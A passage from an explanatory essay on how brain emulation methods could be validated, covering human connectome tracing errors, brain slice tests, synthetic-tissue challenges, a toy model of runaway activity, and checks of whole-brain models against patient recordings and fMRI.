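The team achieved this by putting the fresh tissue straight into fixative, rather than pumping fixative through the blood vessels, as researchers do with laboratory animals and as the prize-winning pig brain required. They judged the neurons and glia to be as well preserved as in earlier rodent samples. That is encouraging for slice tests, because slices can't be fixed through their blood vessels. However, *Ultrastructure of precapillary sphincters and the neurovascular unit* notes that the blood vessels in the sample have collapsed and that the parts of the astrocytes touching them are swollen. This would be a problem if an emulation turned out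 to need accurate glia.

The sample also shows how large the errors are in an uncorrected human reconstruction. People checked a selection of axons by hand and found that the software had missed 11 per cent of the excitatory synapses and 35 per cent of the inhibitory ones. It had also misclassified about one synapse in seven. The raw output contains 2.9 excitatory synapses for every inhibitory one, but after correcting for the errors, Shapson-Coe and colleagues estimate a true ratio of about 2.0.

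An emulation built from the raw output would therefore have about 40 per cent too much excitation relative to inhibition. Reducing inhibition is a standard way to provoke seizures, so the model's activity might well have grown out of control. A single constant like the fly team's could not correct this, because it would scale excitation and inhibition equally. Separate constants for each would correct the average, but would not restore the individual connections that the software had missed.

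Tracing errors distorted some individual connections even more. Most connections in the sample consist of a single synapse, but a few are much stronger. The software found that one pyramidal neuron made at least 19 synapses on a nearby inhibitory cell. When people corrected the tracing of both cells, the number rose to 53. Connections like this one are rare, but 39 per cent of the sample's neurons with plenty of inputs had at least one input of seven synapses or more. A model that used the uncorrected count would give this connection about a third of its true strength, and it is probably one of the connections that matter most to the cell.

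Each study in this section provides part of the test, and so does the MICrONS project's cubic millimetre of mouse cortex.

| Work | Tissue | Recorded living neurons? | Scanned the same synapses with an electron microscope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Complex Events* (2008) | Human | Yes | Yes, six synapses in one pair of cells |
| Holler and colleagues | Mouse | Yes | Yes, in a small number of pairs |
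| MICrONS | Mouse | Yes, about 75,000 neurons | Yes, throughout the sample |
| Campagnola and colleagues | Mouse and human | Yes | No |
| Peng and colleagues | Human | Yes | No |
| Shapson-Coe and colleagues | Human | No | Yes, throughout the sample |

### The labour of checking a scan

Software traced the neurons in the human sample, but people had to correct its mistakes. Shapson-Coe and colleagues produced two versions of the tracing. The version that joined fragments more readily needed an average of 238 repairs of wrongly split pieces and 400 of wrongly merged ones per neuron. The more cautious version needed 504 split repairs and 257 merge repairs. They chose the cautious version, even though it needed more repairs in total. This makes sense for anyone building a model, since a split loses some of a neuron's real connections, whereas a merge gives it connections it never had.

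Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, correcting all of the roughly 16,000 neurons would take one person at least 56,000 hours, or 28 years at 2,000 hours a year. Schons gives 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. The time per neuron was probably much lower here because the slab is so thin that most of each neuron's axon lies outside it. Correcting whole human neurons would take far longer.

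Newer software has reduced this labour by very different amounts. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a system trained on corrections people had already made to a fly connectome. Applied to the nervous system of a male fly, it joined enough fragments to raise the completeness of the connections by 1.3 percentage points. This saved about four person-years of work, or 4 to 8 per cent of the estimated 50 to 100 person-years that such a reconstruction takes.

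Google's PATHFINDER could save much more time. If its eightyfold saving held for human tissue, the 56,000 hours would shrink to 700, or about four months for one person. A single laboratory could reasonably manage that, but a whole brain would still take an enormous amount of work and require further automation.

Some of that may come from general-purpose AI. *ConnectomeBench* (2025) tested whether language models could do proofreading tasks such as recognising what kind of object a fragment belongs to or deciding whether two pieces should be joined. The models did fairly well at both but struggled to spot wrong merges, the more damaging kind of error. AI has improved a lot since then, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

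A slice test needs much less checking than a full reconstruction. If experimenters record from ten neurons, people have to correct the reconstructions of only those ten to test the connections between them. This takes about 35 hours at the rate for the human sample, so labour hasn't stopped anyone from running the test. Modelling everything that happens in the slice would be a bigger job, because each recorded neuron also receives thousands of synapses from cells that nobody recorded.

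### What slices can and cannot show

Slices are well suited to testing models of single cells and local synapses. For example, experimenters can block one type of ion channel with a drug and check whether the model's response changes in the same way as the slice's. Most importantly, slices can test whether modellers can infer function from structure in humans. If modellers could predict the behaviour of human neurons from scans of patients they had never studied, that would remove one of the main reasons for doubting the direct route.

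Tests against slices could not show that an emulation of the whole brain works. A slice has no behaviour to compare with the emulation's, and the tests would miss errors that appear only when distant regions interact. A slice also differs from the same tissue in a living person.

Some of the difference comes from cutting the slice. Missing axons do limited harm to the test, because they are absent from both the scan and the living slice, and the model only has to reproduce the slice. But a severed axon can leave its far end behind, still attached to its synapses. In the scan this end may look like a normal input, although the cell that used to drive it is gone. Modellers would have to identify these ends and treat them as silent. To model a whole brain, they would also have to restore the missing long-range connections, and they could not learn from a slice how strong to make them.

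The cut also separates the tissue from its main sources of neuromodulators. The neurons that supply the cortex with dopamine, noradrenaline and serotonin have their cell bodies deep in the brain, outside the slice. Experimenters can add these chemicals to the solution and record how the neurons change, which would give modellers data on each chemical's effects, but they cannot recover the pattern in which a living brain releases them.

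The solution surrounding a slice and its temperature both affect the results. *Shared and divergent principles of synaptic transmission between cortical excitatory neurons*, a review of rodent and human studies, points out that the calcium in human cerebrospinal fluid can be as low as 1.2 millimolar, and that calcium affects how readily neurons fire and how likely a synapse is to release its transmitter. A model built from recordings made with too much calcium could predict every held-out recording and still have the wrong release probabilities for a living brain. Researchers can avoid this by recording at realistic calcium levels, or at several levels so that the model can learn the effect.

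The patients' illnesses and treatment are harder to correct for. Nearly all the tissue comes from people with epilepsy or brain tumours, and Joseph and colleagues report that slices from epileptic tissue can produce seizure-like activity by themselves. Shapson-Coe and colleagues found strange features in their sample, including unusually large dendritic spines (the small bumps that receive most excitatory synapses) and axons that formed dense whorls. They could not tell whether these were signs of disease or simply rare. A pathologist had judged the tissue normal under a light microscope, but decades of epilepsy or epilepsy drugs could have had subtler effects. Comparing patients with different diseases would help, because a feature found in both epilepsy and tumour patients is less likely to be caused by either disease.

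Disease in the tissue matters less when the slices are used only to test a translation method. A good method should predict a diseased neuron's behaviour from its scan as well as it predicts a healthy neuron's, and a mixture of both would be a harder test. Disease becomes a serious problem when modellers copy parameter values from patients into a model of a healthy brain, which they would have to do wherever the scan did not supply those values.

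Most of the tissue also comes from one part of the brain. Peng's samples and the scanned human sample were both temporal cortex, and Campagnola's were frontal and temporal. Peng said it was unclear whether the one-way wiring extends to other regions. Zanichelli and colleagues report about 16 billion neurons in the cortex and about 69 billion in the cerebellum, so a method that worked perfectly on cortical slices would have been tested only on the kind of tissue that holds less than a fifth of the brain's neurons.

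Brain tissue from people who have died could fill some of these gaps. It can come from any region and from donors without neurological disease, and Joseph and colleagues cite work in which cultured slices of such tissue still showed synaptic plasticity. Its quality depends on how quickly it is collected after death, because RNA, proteins and cell structure soon begin to degrade.

Another practical limit is that few research groups work with living human brain slices. Nogueira and colleagues found that about ten groups produced most of the papers using cultured human slices to study disease. The work requires a hospital and a laboratory close enough together to move living tissue quickly, and a team planning hundreds of matched recordings and scans would need several such partnerships.

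### Cultured neurons and grafts

Human neurons grown from stem cells could supply more data. Zanichelli and colleagues propose large-scale recording from human neurons in a dish to make up for the lack of recordings from living people. Researchers can grow the cells from healthy donors as well as patients, add light-sensitive proteins and activity indicators from the start, and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Scanning the cultures afterwards, as Dalrymple proposed for organoids, would let researchers test structure-to-function rules on far more cells than surgeons can provide.

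Such cells are limited by their immaturity. Nogueira and colleagues report that organoids do not form complete cortical layers, and that turning adult cells into stem cells reverses some signs of ageing in their DNA. They recommend using slices of adult brain as the standard for checking organoids. This suggests that a team validating an emulation should develop its rules on cultured neurons, where data are plentiful, and save the scarce surgical slices for the final test.

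Grafting human neurons into a living animal lets them mature further. Linaro and colleagues (2019) transplanted human cortical neurons, grown from stem cells, into the brains of newborn mice. The cells developed over many months, roughly as slowly as they would in a human brain, and connected to the mouse's own neurons. Some responded to images the mouse saw. Revah and colleagues (2022) grafted whole organoids into newborn rats, and the human neurons grew larger and more complex than those left in a dish.

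A human neuron grafted into a mouse brain can receive natural input from working senses, which a neuron in a slice cannot. Researchers could record from it while the animal watched a film, then scan the same piece of brain and ask modellers to predict the recording. But most of the cell's inputs would come from mouse neurons, with mouse synapses and mouse neuromodulators. A successful prediction would show that the modellers understood the human cell, but it would reveal very little about the human circuit the cell would normally belong to.

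## Testing the method on synthetic tissue

Experimenters who record from a slice know how a few of its neurons behaved, but they know its wiring only through the reconstruction they are trying to check. If two reconstructions disagree, the experimenters may be unable to tell which is closer to the tissue. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) gives an example from the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. Reconstructions of the same fly's circuit differed by a significant fraction of the variation between flies, and model networks trained on the reconstructions broke down when the wiring changed by that much.

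A program generates synthetic tissue, an artificial piece of brain, and simulates the microscope images and recordings that a laboratory would get from it. The reconstruction method receives only this simulated data. The testers know the original tissue exactly, so they can run a known-answer test by scoring the method's model against it.

### From phantom data to the Brain Emulation Challenge

Sandberg and Bostrom proposed such tests in 2008 under the name "phantom datasets". They suggested growing artificial circuits with Randal Koene's program NETMORPH, cutting them into virtual slices, and testing a reconstruction method on many circuits to see how reliable it is.

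*Independently Outgrowing Neurons and Geometry-Based Synapse Formation* (van Ooyen, Carnell and colleagues, 2014) explains how NETMORPH works. In every 200 seconds of simulated time, the tip of each growing fibre may lengthen, turn or split in two, with set probabilities. The team tuned these probabilities until the artificial neurons had the same shapes as real neurons from rat cortex. They let the neurons grow independently of each other for 18 simulated days and placed a synapse wherever an axon crossed a dendrite at a distance of less than 4 micrometres. They had not tuned the program to produce realistic wiring, but the chance of a connection and the number of synapses per connection agreed well with experiments.

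Koene's Carboncopies Foundation has built its Brain Emulation Challenge on an extended version of NETMORPH. According to the Carboncopies Foundation (2024), its software grows a circuit that performs a known function, such as recalling a stored pattern from part of it, and embeds the circuit in artificial tissue. It then produces simulated electron microscope images, electrode recordings and calcium imaging (films of neurons that glow when active). Entrants receive only these data and send back a running model. The foundation returns a score and a report of the errors.

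The foundation modelled this on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs that let computer vision researchers compare their programs on equal terms. *The Brain Emulation Challenge*, the foundation's introduction to the project, describes a series of gradually more realistic levels.

The early levels are simple. According to *Challenge Level 1*, the tissue contains a handful of neurons of two easily distinguished types, with empty space between them instead of glia and blood vessels. Each neuron is just a cell body and an axon, and one neuron connects to another through at most one synapse. Level 2 adds branching axons and dendrites made of straight segments. Its simulated microscope produces 81,000 images of a block 150 micrometres square and 40 micrometres deep, which take up 3.6 gigabytes (*Challenge Level 2*). The images of the human sample from the previous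 section take up nearly 400,000 times as much space.

The challenge has no results yet because nobody can enter it. In mid-2024 the foundation expected to launch it within months, but in December 2025 it was still approaching launch. In October 2026 the Level 1 data were listed as "in preparation", and the Level 2 download links were disabled. The foundation has described some practice circuits with public answers, including a seven-neuron circuit that computes "exclusive or" (one input or the other, but not both).

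### Scoring a ten-neuron circuit

The foundation considers function the most important part of the score. It gives the original circuit and the entrant's model the same inputs and compares their responses. It also compares their wiring and lists the changes that would turn the entrant's circuit into the original (*Meaningful operations in core neuronal circuits*). Its scoring software, described in *BrainGenix-EVM*, is also meant to compare synapse positions, neuron types and firing patterns, but the foundation warns that some of these features may not work yet.

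Suppose a synthetic circuit has ten neurons and 20 connections, out of a possible 90. Neurons 1 to 7 compute exclusive or, and neurons 8 to 10 stay silent during this task. A reconstruction method makes two mistakes:

- Where the axons of neurons 8 and 9 touch, it attaches the end of neuron 8's axon to neuron 9. Three connections that belong to neuron 8 now appear to come from neuron 9, so the method has missed three real connections and invented three.
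- It overlooks one faint synapse, which carries the inhibition that keeps the output neuron quiet when both inputs fire.

The method therefore reports 19 connections, of which 16 are real.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Real connections found | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| Reported connections that are real | 16 of 19 | 84% |
| Pairs classified correctly | 83 of 90 | 92% |
| Changes needed to correct the wiring | 4 added, 3 removed | 7 |
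| Input combinations answered correctly | 3 of 4 | 75% |

The 92 per cent is misleadingly high because most pairs of neurons have no connection. An entrant who reported no connections would still classify 70 of the 90 pairs (78 per cent) correctly. The first two measures are harder to inflate, and the list of changes is more useful than any of the percentages. Three connections missing from neuron 8 and the same three added to neuron 9 point to a tracing error between those two cells.

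The number of wiring errors is a poor guide to how well the model works. The model fails when both inputs fire, solely because of one overlooked synapse. If the entrant corrected only that synapse, the wiring would still need six changes, but the model would get all four input combinations right. The mix-up between neurons 8 and 9 has no effect while both are silent, but it would matter if an input made one fire without the other.

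A functional test can therefore only find errors in the parts of the circuit that its inputs reach. Because of degeneracy, a model could also pass with the wrong wiring throughout. An entrant who trained a network to reproduce the recordings might therefore score well on function. The wiring scores would expose this, which is a good reason to give them enough weight.

### Known-answer tests that researchers have run

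Other researchers have already run known-answer tests on parts of the problem. A team led by Adam Charles, a biomedical engineer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote a simulator called NAOMi to test software that extracts neural activity from microscope films. NAOMi simulates both the brain activity and the distortions that imaging adds (Simons Foundation, 2021). Charles used artificial data because people who mark the cells by hand often make mistakes, so their labels are an unreliable answer key.

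*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) tested translation more directly, using a simulated zebrafish in which the researchers knew how one group of neurons drove another. They compared two models. The first, which had no information about the wiring, largely missed the influence of the first group and attributed the activity to connections within the second. The other model was given the connections that existed between the groups but not their strengths, and it recovered which ones were excitatory or inhibitory and how strong they were relative to each other. This supports the idea that a connectome narrows down the possible models, at least for a circuit in which the wiring explains the activity.

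Known-answer tests can also expose faults in how researchers judge models. To show that a connectome matters, modellers often compare it with shuffled wiring. They adjust whatever the connectome leaves open, such as neuron excitability, until the model with the real wiring works, then use the same settings for the shuffled version. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, tested this procedure on artificial scores with a planted answer. In one scenario, the "real" wiring was better only when one unmeasured parameter was low, and it was slightly worse on average, by 0.015. The procedure made it look better by 0.028 because it kept only the settings at which the real wiring did well, and most of those favoured it over the shuffled wiring.

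The shuffling test on the fly's feeding circuit, described earlier, followed this procedure, since Shiu and colleagues had set their constant using the real connectome. The difference they found was so large that their conclusion may well hold, but adjusting the constant separately for each shuffled brain would be a fairer control. Without a known answer built into the synthetic tissue, it would be hard to show that the usual control can get the direction of an effect wrong.

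### Which details a model can leave out

Sandberg and Bostrom proposed another test that needs no tissue. Modellers would build a "gold standard" model of a small circuit at the highest possible resolution, then build simpler versions to see how far these could depart from it before the behaviour noticeably changed. This would help settle how much detail an emulation needs.

The answer greatly affects how much computing an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that running a human brain at its natural speed takes about 10¹⁸ operations a second as a network of spiking neurons, 10²² if the model includes ion channels, and 10²⁵ if it also includes the concentrations of small molecules. If modellers could show that the molecules and channels can be left out, they would cut the computing by a factor of ten million.

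A modeller runs the detailed model many times to measure how much its activity varies between runs. The modeller then removes one detail, such as a type of ion channel, and runs the model again on the same inputs. If the activity changes by less than the normal variation, the detail is a candidate for removal. In a simulation the modeller can record every neuron and disturb any of them, which no one can do in living tissue.

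Components that matter little individually can be necessary together, so testing them one at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose a neuron has two types of potassium channel, and either is enough to stop it firing out of control. Removing one type changes very little, because the other takes over. A modeller who tested them separately would conclude that neither was needed, remove both, and end up with a neuron that never stops firing. *ApproxBrain* (2026) raises the same problem for programs that search a network for the part responsible for a behaviour. It also points out that researchers who trim connectome models usually check a single behaviour against a single threshold. A model trimmed until it can only just feed may have lost the parts it needs to groom.

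The choice of test also affects which model looks better. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, the standard artificial network fitted ordinary activity best, so a modeller who compared only ordinary activity would have decided that the biological details were unnecessary. Comparisons can also be biased towards the detailed model. If the simpler model keeps settings chosen for the detailed one, it will perform worse than it could, much as shuffled wiring does in Liu's example, so modellers should retune it before comparing.

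Even a careful comparison tests only the mechanisms included in the gold standard. If biologists have not discovered a mechanism, or cannot yet quantify it, the most detailed model will lack it, and no comparison can show that it matters.

### The circularity objection

Synthetic tissue has the same weakness. Suppose gap junctions help three pairs of neurons in a real circuit fire together, and the designers of the synthetic version leave them out. A method that ignores gap junctions can then score 100 per cent on the synthetic circuit and get the real one wrong. Similarly, in a synthetic worm without neuropeptides, a model built from the wiring alone would correctly predict that stimulating the neuron RID does almost nothing, but that prediction would be wrong for the real animal.

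A method could also do very well on synthetic tissue by taking a shortcut. In a circuit grown by van Ooyen's rule, every axon that crosses close enough to a dendrite forms a synapse, so a method could predict the wiring from the paths of the fibres without finding a single synapse in the images. Real axons often pass close to dendrites without connecting to them, and van Ooyen and colleagues say that the synapses their rule forms should be seen as potential ones.

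The problem is worse for structure-to-function inference, because the designers of the synthetic tissue have to write the rule that the method is supposed to find. If they make a synapse's strength proportional to its area, a method that assumes the same rule will pass, whether or not the rule is true of human synapses. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) identifies a shortage of data that pair detailed molecular scans with recordings of the same tissue under controlled disturbance. Synthetic tissue can provide any number of such pairs, but they contain no new information about biology, which has to come from recording and scanning real neurons, including those in human slices.

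A failure is therefore much more informative than a pass, which shows only that the method can recover what the designers put into the synthetic tissue. If a method cannot recover a circuit of ten neurons from clean images, nobody should trust it with a human brain. A failure still needs investigation, because software trained on real micrographs might do badly on simulated ones just because they look different.

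Some flaws in a generator are easy to find by comparing its output with real tissue. *Contextual Cellular Growth (ConCeG) of neural cells* (2026) describes artificial grey matter made for simulating MRI scans. The artificial tissue had too many large gaps between cells compared with tissue reconstructed from electron microscope images, but its overall organisation was similar. Such a comparison can help correct the shapes and spacing of cells, but not a signal that leaves no trace in the images.

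The Carboncopies Foundation accepts much of this criticism. It considers it "almost certain" that some of its assumptions about how neurons encode information are wrong or incomplete. But it replies that nobody who reconstructs a real brain will have the right assumptions either, so a method has to cope with surprises anyway. It suggests thinking of the synthetic tissue as coming from a newly discovered species, related to known animals but different in unexpected ways. It expects to improve the generator as entrants improve their methods.

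That is a good argument for using synthetic tissue to find bugs. Modellers working with real tissue can hide a tracing error without noticing, but missed synapses would be obvious in synthetic tissue because the testers know how many there are. They could also tell whether an error came from the imaging, the tracing or the model by giving the method perfect data for one step at a time, which is impossible with a real brain.

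Tests on synthetic tissue are less useful for guarding against missing biology, since the designers can only include mechanisms they have thought of. But they could test whether a method detects that something is missing. For example, they could add neuropeptides that affect the recordings but don't appear in the images. A good method would show that the wiring could not explain the activity, while a bad one would adjust the synapses until the model fitted, and would probably do the same with human tissue.

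Synthetic tests are also cheap, and researchers can repeat them as often as they like, so they could use them to rehearse experiments on scarce real tissue. The Carboncopies Foundation and the Brain Preservation Foundation offer $100,000 for the first convincing demonstration of reading a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses. In its newsletter, *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), the Carboncopies Foundation says it plans to provide a synthetic counterpart for each example experiment it is designing for the prize. Researchers could then find out whether their decoding method works at all before they train and scan an animal.

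Synthetic tissue also helps a team avoid the risk of making emulated animals suffer. Developers can run a faulty ten-neuron circuit thousands of times, and it is very hard to believe that such a circuit could suffer. This advantage would shrink if the tissue became much larger and more realistic, and an artificial brain with the abilities of a mouse would raise the same concerns as an emulated mouse.

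## From validated parts to a working human brain

Suppose a team on the direct route has passed every test it could run without a whole brain. Its method recovers synthetic circuits from simulated images, and its models predict recordings from brain slices of patients whose tissue the team has never studied. The team then applies the method to a scan of a complete human brain and runs the resulting model.

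A brain consists of its cells, their connections and the chemicals around them, so a model that gets all of these right will behave as the brain does. Anyone who thinks brain emulation is possible has to accept this. But tests on slices and synthetic tissue can only show that some kinds of parts are right, within a margin of error, under the conditions in a dish. To conclude that the whole model will work, the team must also assume that the untested parts resemble the tested ones, that small errors stay small once the parts are connected, and that nothing essential happens only in an intact brain.

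Zanichelli and colleagues call emulation "the integrative test of the entire pipeline", because comparing a running model with the original's activity and behaviour can reveal a fault in any earlier step. On the direct route, the first emulation the team could test this way would be a human one.

### What exists only in a whole brain

Many brain circuits are loops between distant regions. The cortex sends signals to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, which sends signals back. Other loops pass through the hippocampus, the cerebellum and the basal ganglia, a group of structures that helps select actions.

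The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate rat cortex in great detail, had to leave out these loops. Its most recent major model has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how the modellers replaced the missing outside input with random noise injected into each neuron, then calibrated the model until its spontaneous activity resembled that of a living animal. This was a sensible way to get the model running, but it could hide mistakes. If the circuit's own connections were slightly too weak, stronger noise would compensate, and the error would reappear when somebody replaced the noise with the rest of a brain.

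Sleep and waking also depend on regions that a cortical slice lacks. Small groups of neurons in the brainstem and hypothalamus switch the whole brain between states, largely by releasing neuromodulators. Most of the cortex's noradrenaline, for example, comes from a few tens of thousands of neurons in the brainstem. A whole-brain model has to release the right amounts of these neuromodulators at the right times by itself. An error affecting less than a millionth of the brain's neurons could leave an emulation unable to sleep or unable to wake. Surgeons have no reason to remove healthy brainstem tissue, so the team would have very little living human tissue for testing its models of these neurons.

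The brain also receives constant signals from the heart, lungs and gut, and hormones reach it through the blood. Some evidence suggests these signals matter even when a person is lying still. *Imitating and exploring the human brain's resting and task-performing states* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of one person's brain with up to 20 billion neurons. The model's resting activity came closer to the person's own when it included the circuit that senses the body's internal state. A slice test involves no body, so it cannot show whether an emulation models these signals well enough.

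Finally, every neuron in the emulation needs a starting voltage, calcium concentration and level of each neuromodulator. Micrographs don't show these, and the values at death would be of little use anyway. When the blood supply stops, neurons run out of energy within minutes and lose the differences in ion concentration that let them fire. The team would have to give the neurons plausible resting values and let activity build up.

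There is good reason to think this could work. During some heart operations, surgeons cool the patient and stop the circulation until the brain's electrical activity falls silent, and patients usually wake up with their memories. Long-term memory therefore doesn't depend on uninterrupted activity. But those patients restart with living cells whose chemistry is largely intact. A model with strong feedback may have several stable patterns of activity, including silence and seizure, and its starting values can determine which one it settles into.

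### A small error in a strong loop

A toy model shows how a method could pass a slice test and still fail in a whole brain. It treats the brain as one group of neurons that excite each other. When a signal of size 1 enters the group, the neurons' response returns to them through their connections as a signal of size w, which produces another of size w², and so on. The group therefore amplifies its input by a factor of 1 + w + w² + ... = 1/(1 − w). If w reaches 1, activity grows without limit.

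Suppose w is 0.95 in the whole brain, with 0.6 coming from local connections and 0.35 from long-range loops. Cutting a slice removes the long-range loops, so w in the slice is 0.6. Suppose also that the team's rule for converting synapse size into strength makes every connection too strong or too weak by the same small percentage.

| Error in connection strength | Amplification in the slice (w = 0.6) | Amplification in the whole brain (w = 0.95) |
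|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 20 |
| 3% too weak | 2.4 | 13 |
| 3% too strong | 2.6 | 47 |
| 6% too strong | 2.7 | activity runs away |

A 6 per cent error in the connection strengths changes the slice's response by only a tenth, which could easily go undetected if the tissue's own responses vary by more than that from trial to trial. In the whole brain, the same error makes activity grow out of control. To keep the whole brain's amplification within a tenth of the correct value, the team would have to get the connection strengths right to within about half a per cent.

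The values 0.6 and 0.95 are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured w for a human brain. The model is linear, treats billions of neurons as one group, and folds inhibition into a single number. It also assumes that every synapse is wrong in the same direction, because independent errors would mostly cancel.

The most important omission is that real brains regulate their own activity. When excitatory neurons fire more, they also drive inhibitory neurons, which restrain them within milliseconds. Over hours or days, neurons that fire too much weaken their inputs. An emulation with accurate versions of both mechanisms might correct a 6 per cent error by itself. Real brains cope with much larger disturbances, such as alcohol, fever and the loss of cells with age.

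But the team would have to model the regulation correctly. Slow regulation could not stop a seizure that builds up in seconds, so the model would depend on fast inhibition, and the tracing software missed inhibitory synapses more often than other synapses in the large human sample. Regulation can fail even in a real brain, as it does in epilepsy. A team could study both kinds of regulation in cultured slices, for instance by keeping a slice overactive for several days and checking that the model adjusts as the tissue does.

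It is also unclear how close a real brain is to the point at which activity runs away. Lu and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that the brain operates near a critical point between order and disorder, which corresponds to w = 1 in the toy model. One statistical sign of this is that bursts of activity come in all sizes, with larger ones rarer in a regular proportion. Their model did not show this pattern with 0.05 or 0.2 billion neurons, came close with 1 billion, and came closer with 5 billion. These results come from simplified models of one person's brain, but if they hold for real brains, some properties of the whole brain appear only at a scale far larger than any slice or organoid.

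Learning makes the problem worse because its errors build up over time. If the emulation's plasticity rules strengthen its connections by 0.1 per cent a day too much, and nothing corrects this, the connections would drift by about 1 per cent over the ten days that a slice is kept alive, which nobody would notice. In the toy model, w would rise from 0.95 to 1 in about 51 days, so an emulation could pass every test in its first month and fail in its second.

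### Recordings from living people

Human data could replace part of an animal integration test. During brain surgery, researchers can insert a Neuropixels probe, a thin silicon needle with hundreds of recording contacts, into the patient's cortex. In one series of operations, they recorded 596 neurons in eight patients. The neurons were in intact brains, with their long-range inputs, neuromodulators and blood supply in place. But 596 is only about one in 144 million of the neurons in a human brain, and an operation allows only a short recording. Zanichelli and colleagues note that such probes detect spikes with millisecond precision but record only a sparse sample of neurons along the electrode's path.

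Surgery could also allow a better version of the slice test. If the surgeon is going to remove that piece of cortex anyway, researchers could record from it in place, then scan it and ask modellers to predict the recording. The difficulty is that the scan would show the wiring inside the sample but not the signals the rest of the brain was sending to it, so the modellers would have to estimate those signals.

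Doctors sometimes leave electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy for a week or two to find the source of their seizures. Researchers can use these electrodes to record brain activity while the patients sleep, wake, talk and remember. Some paralysed people have had implants for years, which they use to control a computer. Researchers could use these implants to record how the activity of a few hundred neurons changes as someone practises a skill, then check an emulation's long-term learning against the recordings.

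Doctors can also send a small pulse of current through one electrode and record the response at others, which tests long-range loops in a living person by perturbing them. Based on the toy model, one thing to measure is how long the response lasts. If a single neuron's response fades over about 20 milliseconds, the group's response fades over 20/(1 − w) milliseconds, which is 50 in the slice and 400 in the whole brain. If an emulation's connections were 3 per cent too strong, the 400 milliseconds would become about 930. Real responses are more complicated, but modellers could compare how long they last with how long the emulation's last, before the emulation did anything as complex as talking.

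Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Zanichelli and colleagues consider EEG and functional MRI too imprecise to provide the detail an emulation needs, but both are useful for checking the whole system. Sleep has well-known stages with distinctive brain waves, and some of these waves depend on the loop between the thalamus and the cortex. An emulation that never produced these waves, or that produced the pattern of a seizure, would be faulty.

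Anaesthetics would make a harder test. Propofol, a common one, works mainly by strengthening a type of inhibitory synapse. Experimenters could measure this effect on human synapses in a slice, build it into the emulation, and check whether the emulation's brain waves changed as patients' do when they lose consciousness. They would not have tuned the emulation to produce that change. Hospitals anaesthetise so many people that there would be plenty of human data to compare against, at several doses and for patients of all ages.

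All these tests have a limitation that the animal tests do not. Researchers can train a mouse, record from it, and soon afterwards kill it to scan its brain. They are not allowed to kill a person to get a scan, so they would normally have to compare an emulation of one person with recordings of other people, or record someone and wait, perhaps for decades, until that person died.

### Emulating separate human parts

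Another substitute is to emulate a human part that works largely by itself. The retina, which Koene as well as Sandberg and Bostrom favoured, is the best candidate. Light goes in, and spikes come out along about a million fibres of the optic nerve. Researchers can keep donated human retinas alive long enough to project images onto them and record the output. They could then scan the same retina and compare the model's responses with the recorded ones. This would test the scan, the tracing and the inference of function together in one complete human organ.

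But the retina is a poor guide to the rest of the brain. It receives few signals back from the brain, which makes it easy to test but means that a perfect retinal emulation would reveal very little about errors in long-range loops. It also doesn't sleep or store memories as the cortex does.

A team might try to build up from there by adding the thalamus and then the visual cortex, using recordings from patients in place of the parts still missing. But recorded input stays the same whatever the model does. In a real loop, excess activity in the cortex would change what the thalamus sent back. If the thalamus is only a recording, the loop stays open, and w in the toy model stays at 0.6. A model could therefore pass every test with recorded input and still develop runaway activity once a working thalamus replaced the recording.

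The loop has to contain living tissue or a model that responds. Researchers can grow human organoids that resemble the thalamus and the cortex side by side, and the two form connections. A team could record from this pair, scan it and test whether an emulation reproduced the feedback between them. The tissue would be immature, but this seems to be the closest anyone could come to testing a long-range human loop without a whole brain.

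### A model with 20 billion neurons

The most ambitious whole-brain human models come from Fudan University, which also produced the 86-billion-neuron simulation described at the start. Lu and colleagues aimed to show that a "digital twin brain" becomes more like its biological counterpart as it gets larger and its architecture gets more realistic.

They started with scans of one person. MRI measured the grey matter in each of 16,043 small blocks, called voxels, and this set the number of neurons in each. A PET scan, which tracks a radioactive marker, gave the density of synapses. Diffusion MRI, which follows the movement of water along nerve fibres, gave the approximate number of connections between voxels. The largest version had 20 billion simple spiking neurons and 2 trillion synapses, or 100 per neuron. By their own figures, a real human neuron has more than 1,000.

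The team then fitted the model to the person's fMRI recordings by injecting currents into the simulated thalamus and adjusting them until its signals matched the real ones. The correlation was 0.977 on the left side and 0.981 on the right, where 1 is a perfect match. With the thalamus driving the rest of the model, they compared simulated and real signals across the whole brain.

| Comparison with the person's fMRI at rest | Correlation |
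|---|---|
| Thalamus, left and right (fitted) | 0.977 and 0.981 |
| All voxels | 0.624 |
| Functional connectivity (which regions rise and fall together) | 0.551 |

The last two figures are the informative ones, because the team tuned the currents only in the thalamus. A correlation of 0.624 means the model accounts for about 39 per cent of the variation in a voxel's signal. Some of this may reflect changes in signal across the whole brain with breathing and alertness, which a model driven from one central region could reproduce fairly easily.

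Other versions have higher figures. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes the platform, gives an average of 0.75 across the cortex while the person was judging pictures. (It also reports that the model's activity predicted the person's ratings, with a correlation of 0.655.) In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), the fitted signals match the real ones with an average correlation of 0.93. These figures partly measure how well the fitting worked, so they are weaker evidence that the model is right than their size suggests.

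### Why agreement with fMRI does not confirm the wiring

The model of Lu and colleagues certainly has the wrong wiring between individual neurons. Diffusion MRI cannot show individual connections, so the team drew them at random from probabilities. Another draw would connect different neurons and should match the fMRI about equally well. In the largest version, each voxel contains about 1.2 million neurons but yields only one signal, so a modeller could rewire those neurons in countless ways without changing the signal much.

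The team's experiments show what fMRI can and cannot detect. The match got worse as they progressively replaced the measured long-distance connections with connections between neighbours, so fMRI does provide evidence about the large-scale layout of a brain. They also removed the connections from the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, to the areas that process them further. The match fell significantly in the hippocampus but barely changed over the whole brain. A developer who looked only at the overall score could miss the loss of those connections, which would be disastrous for a person's sight.

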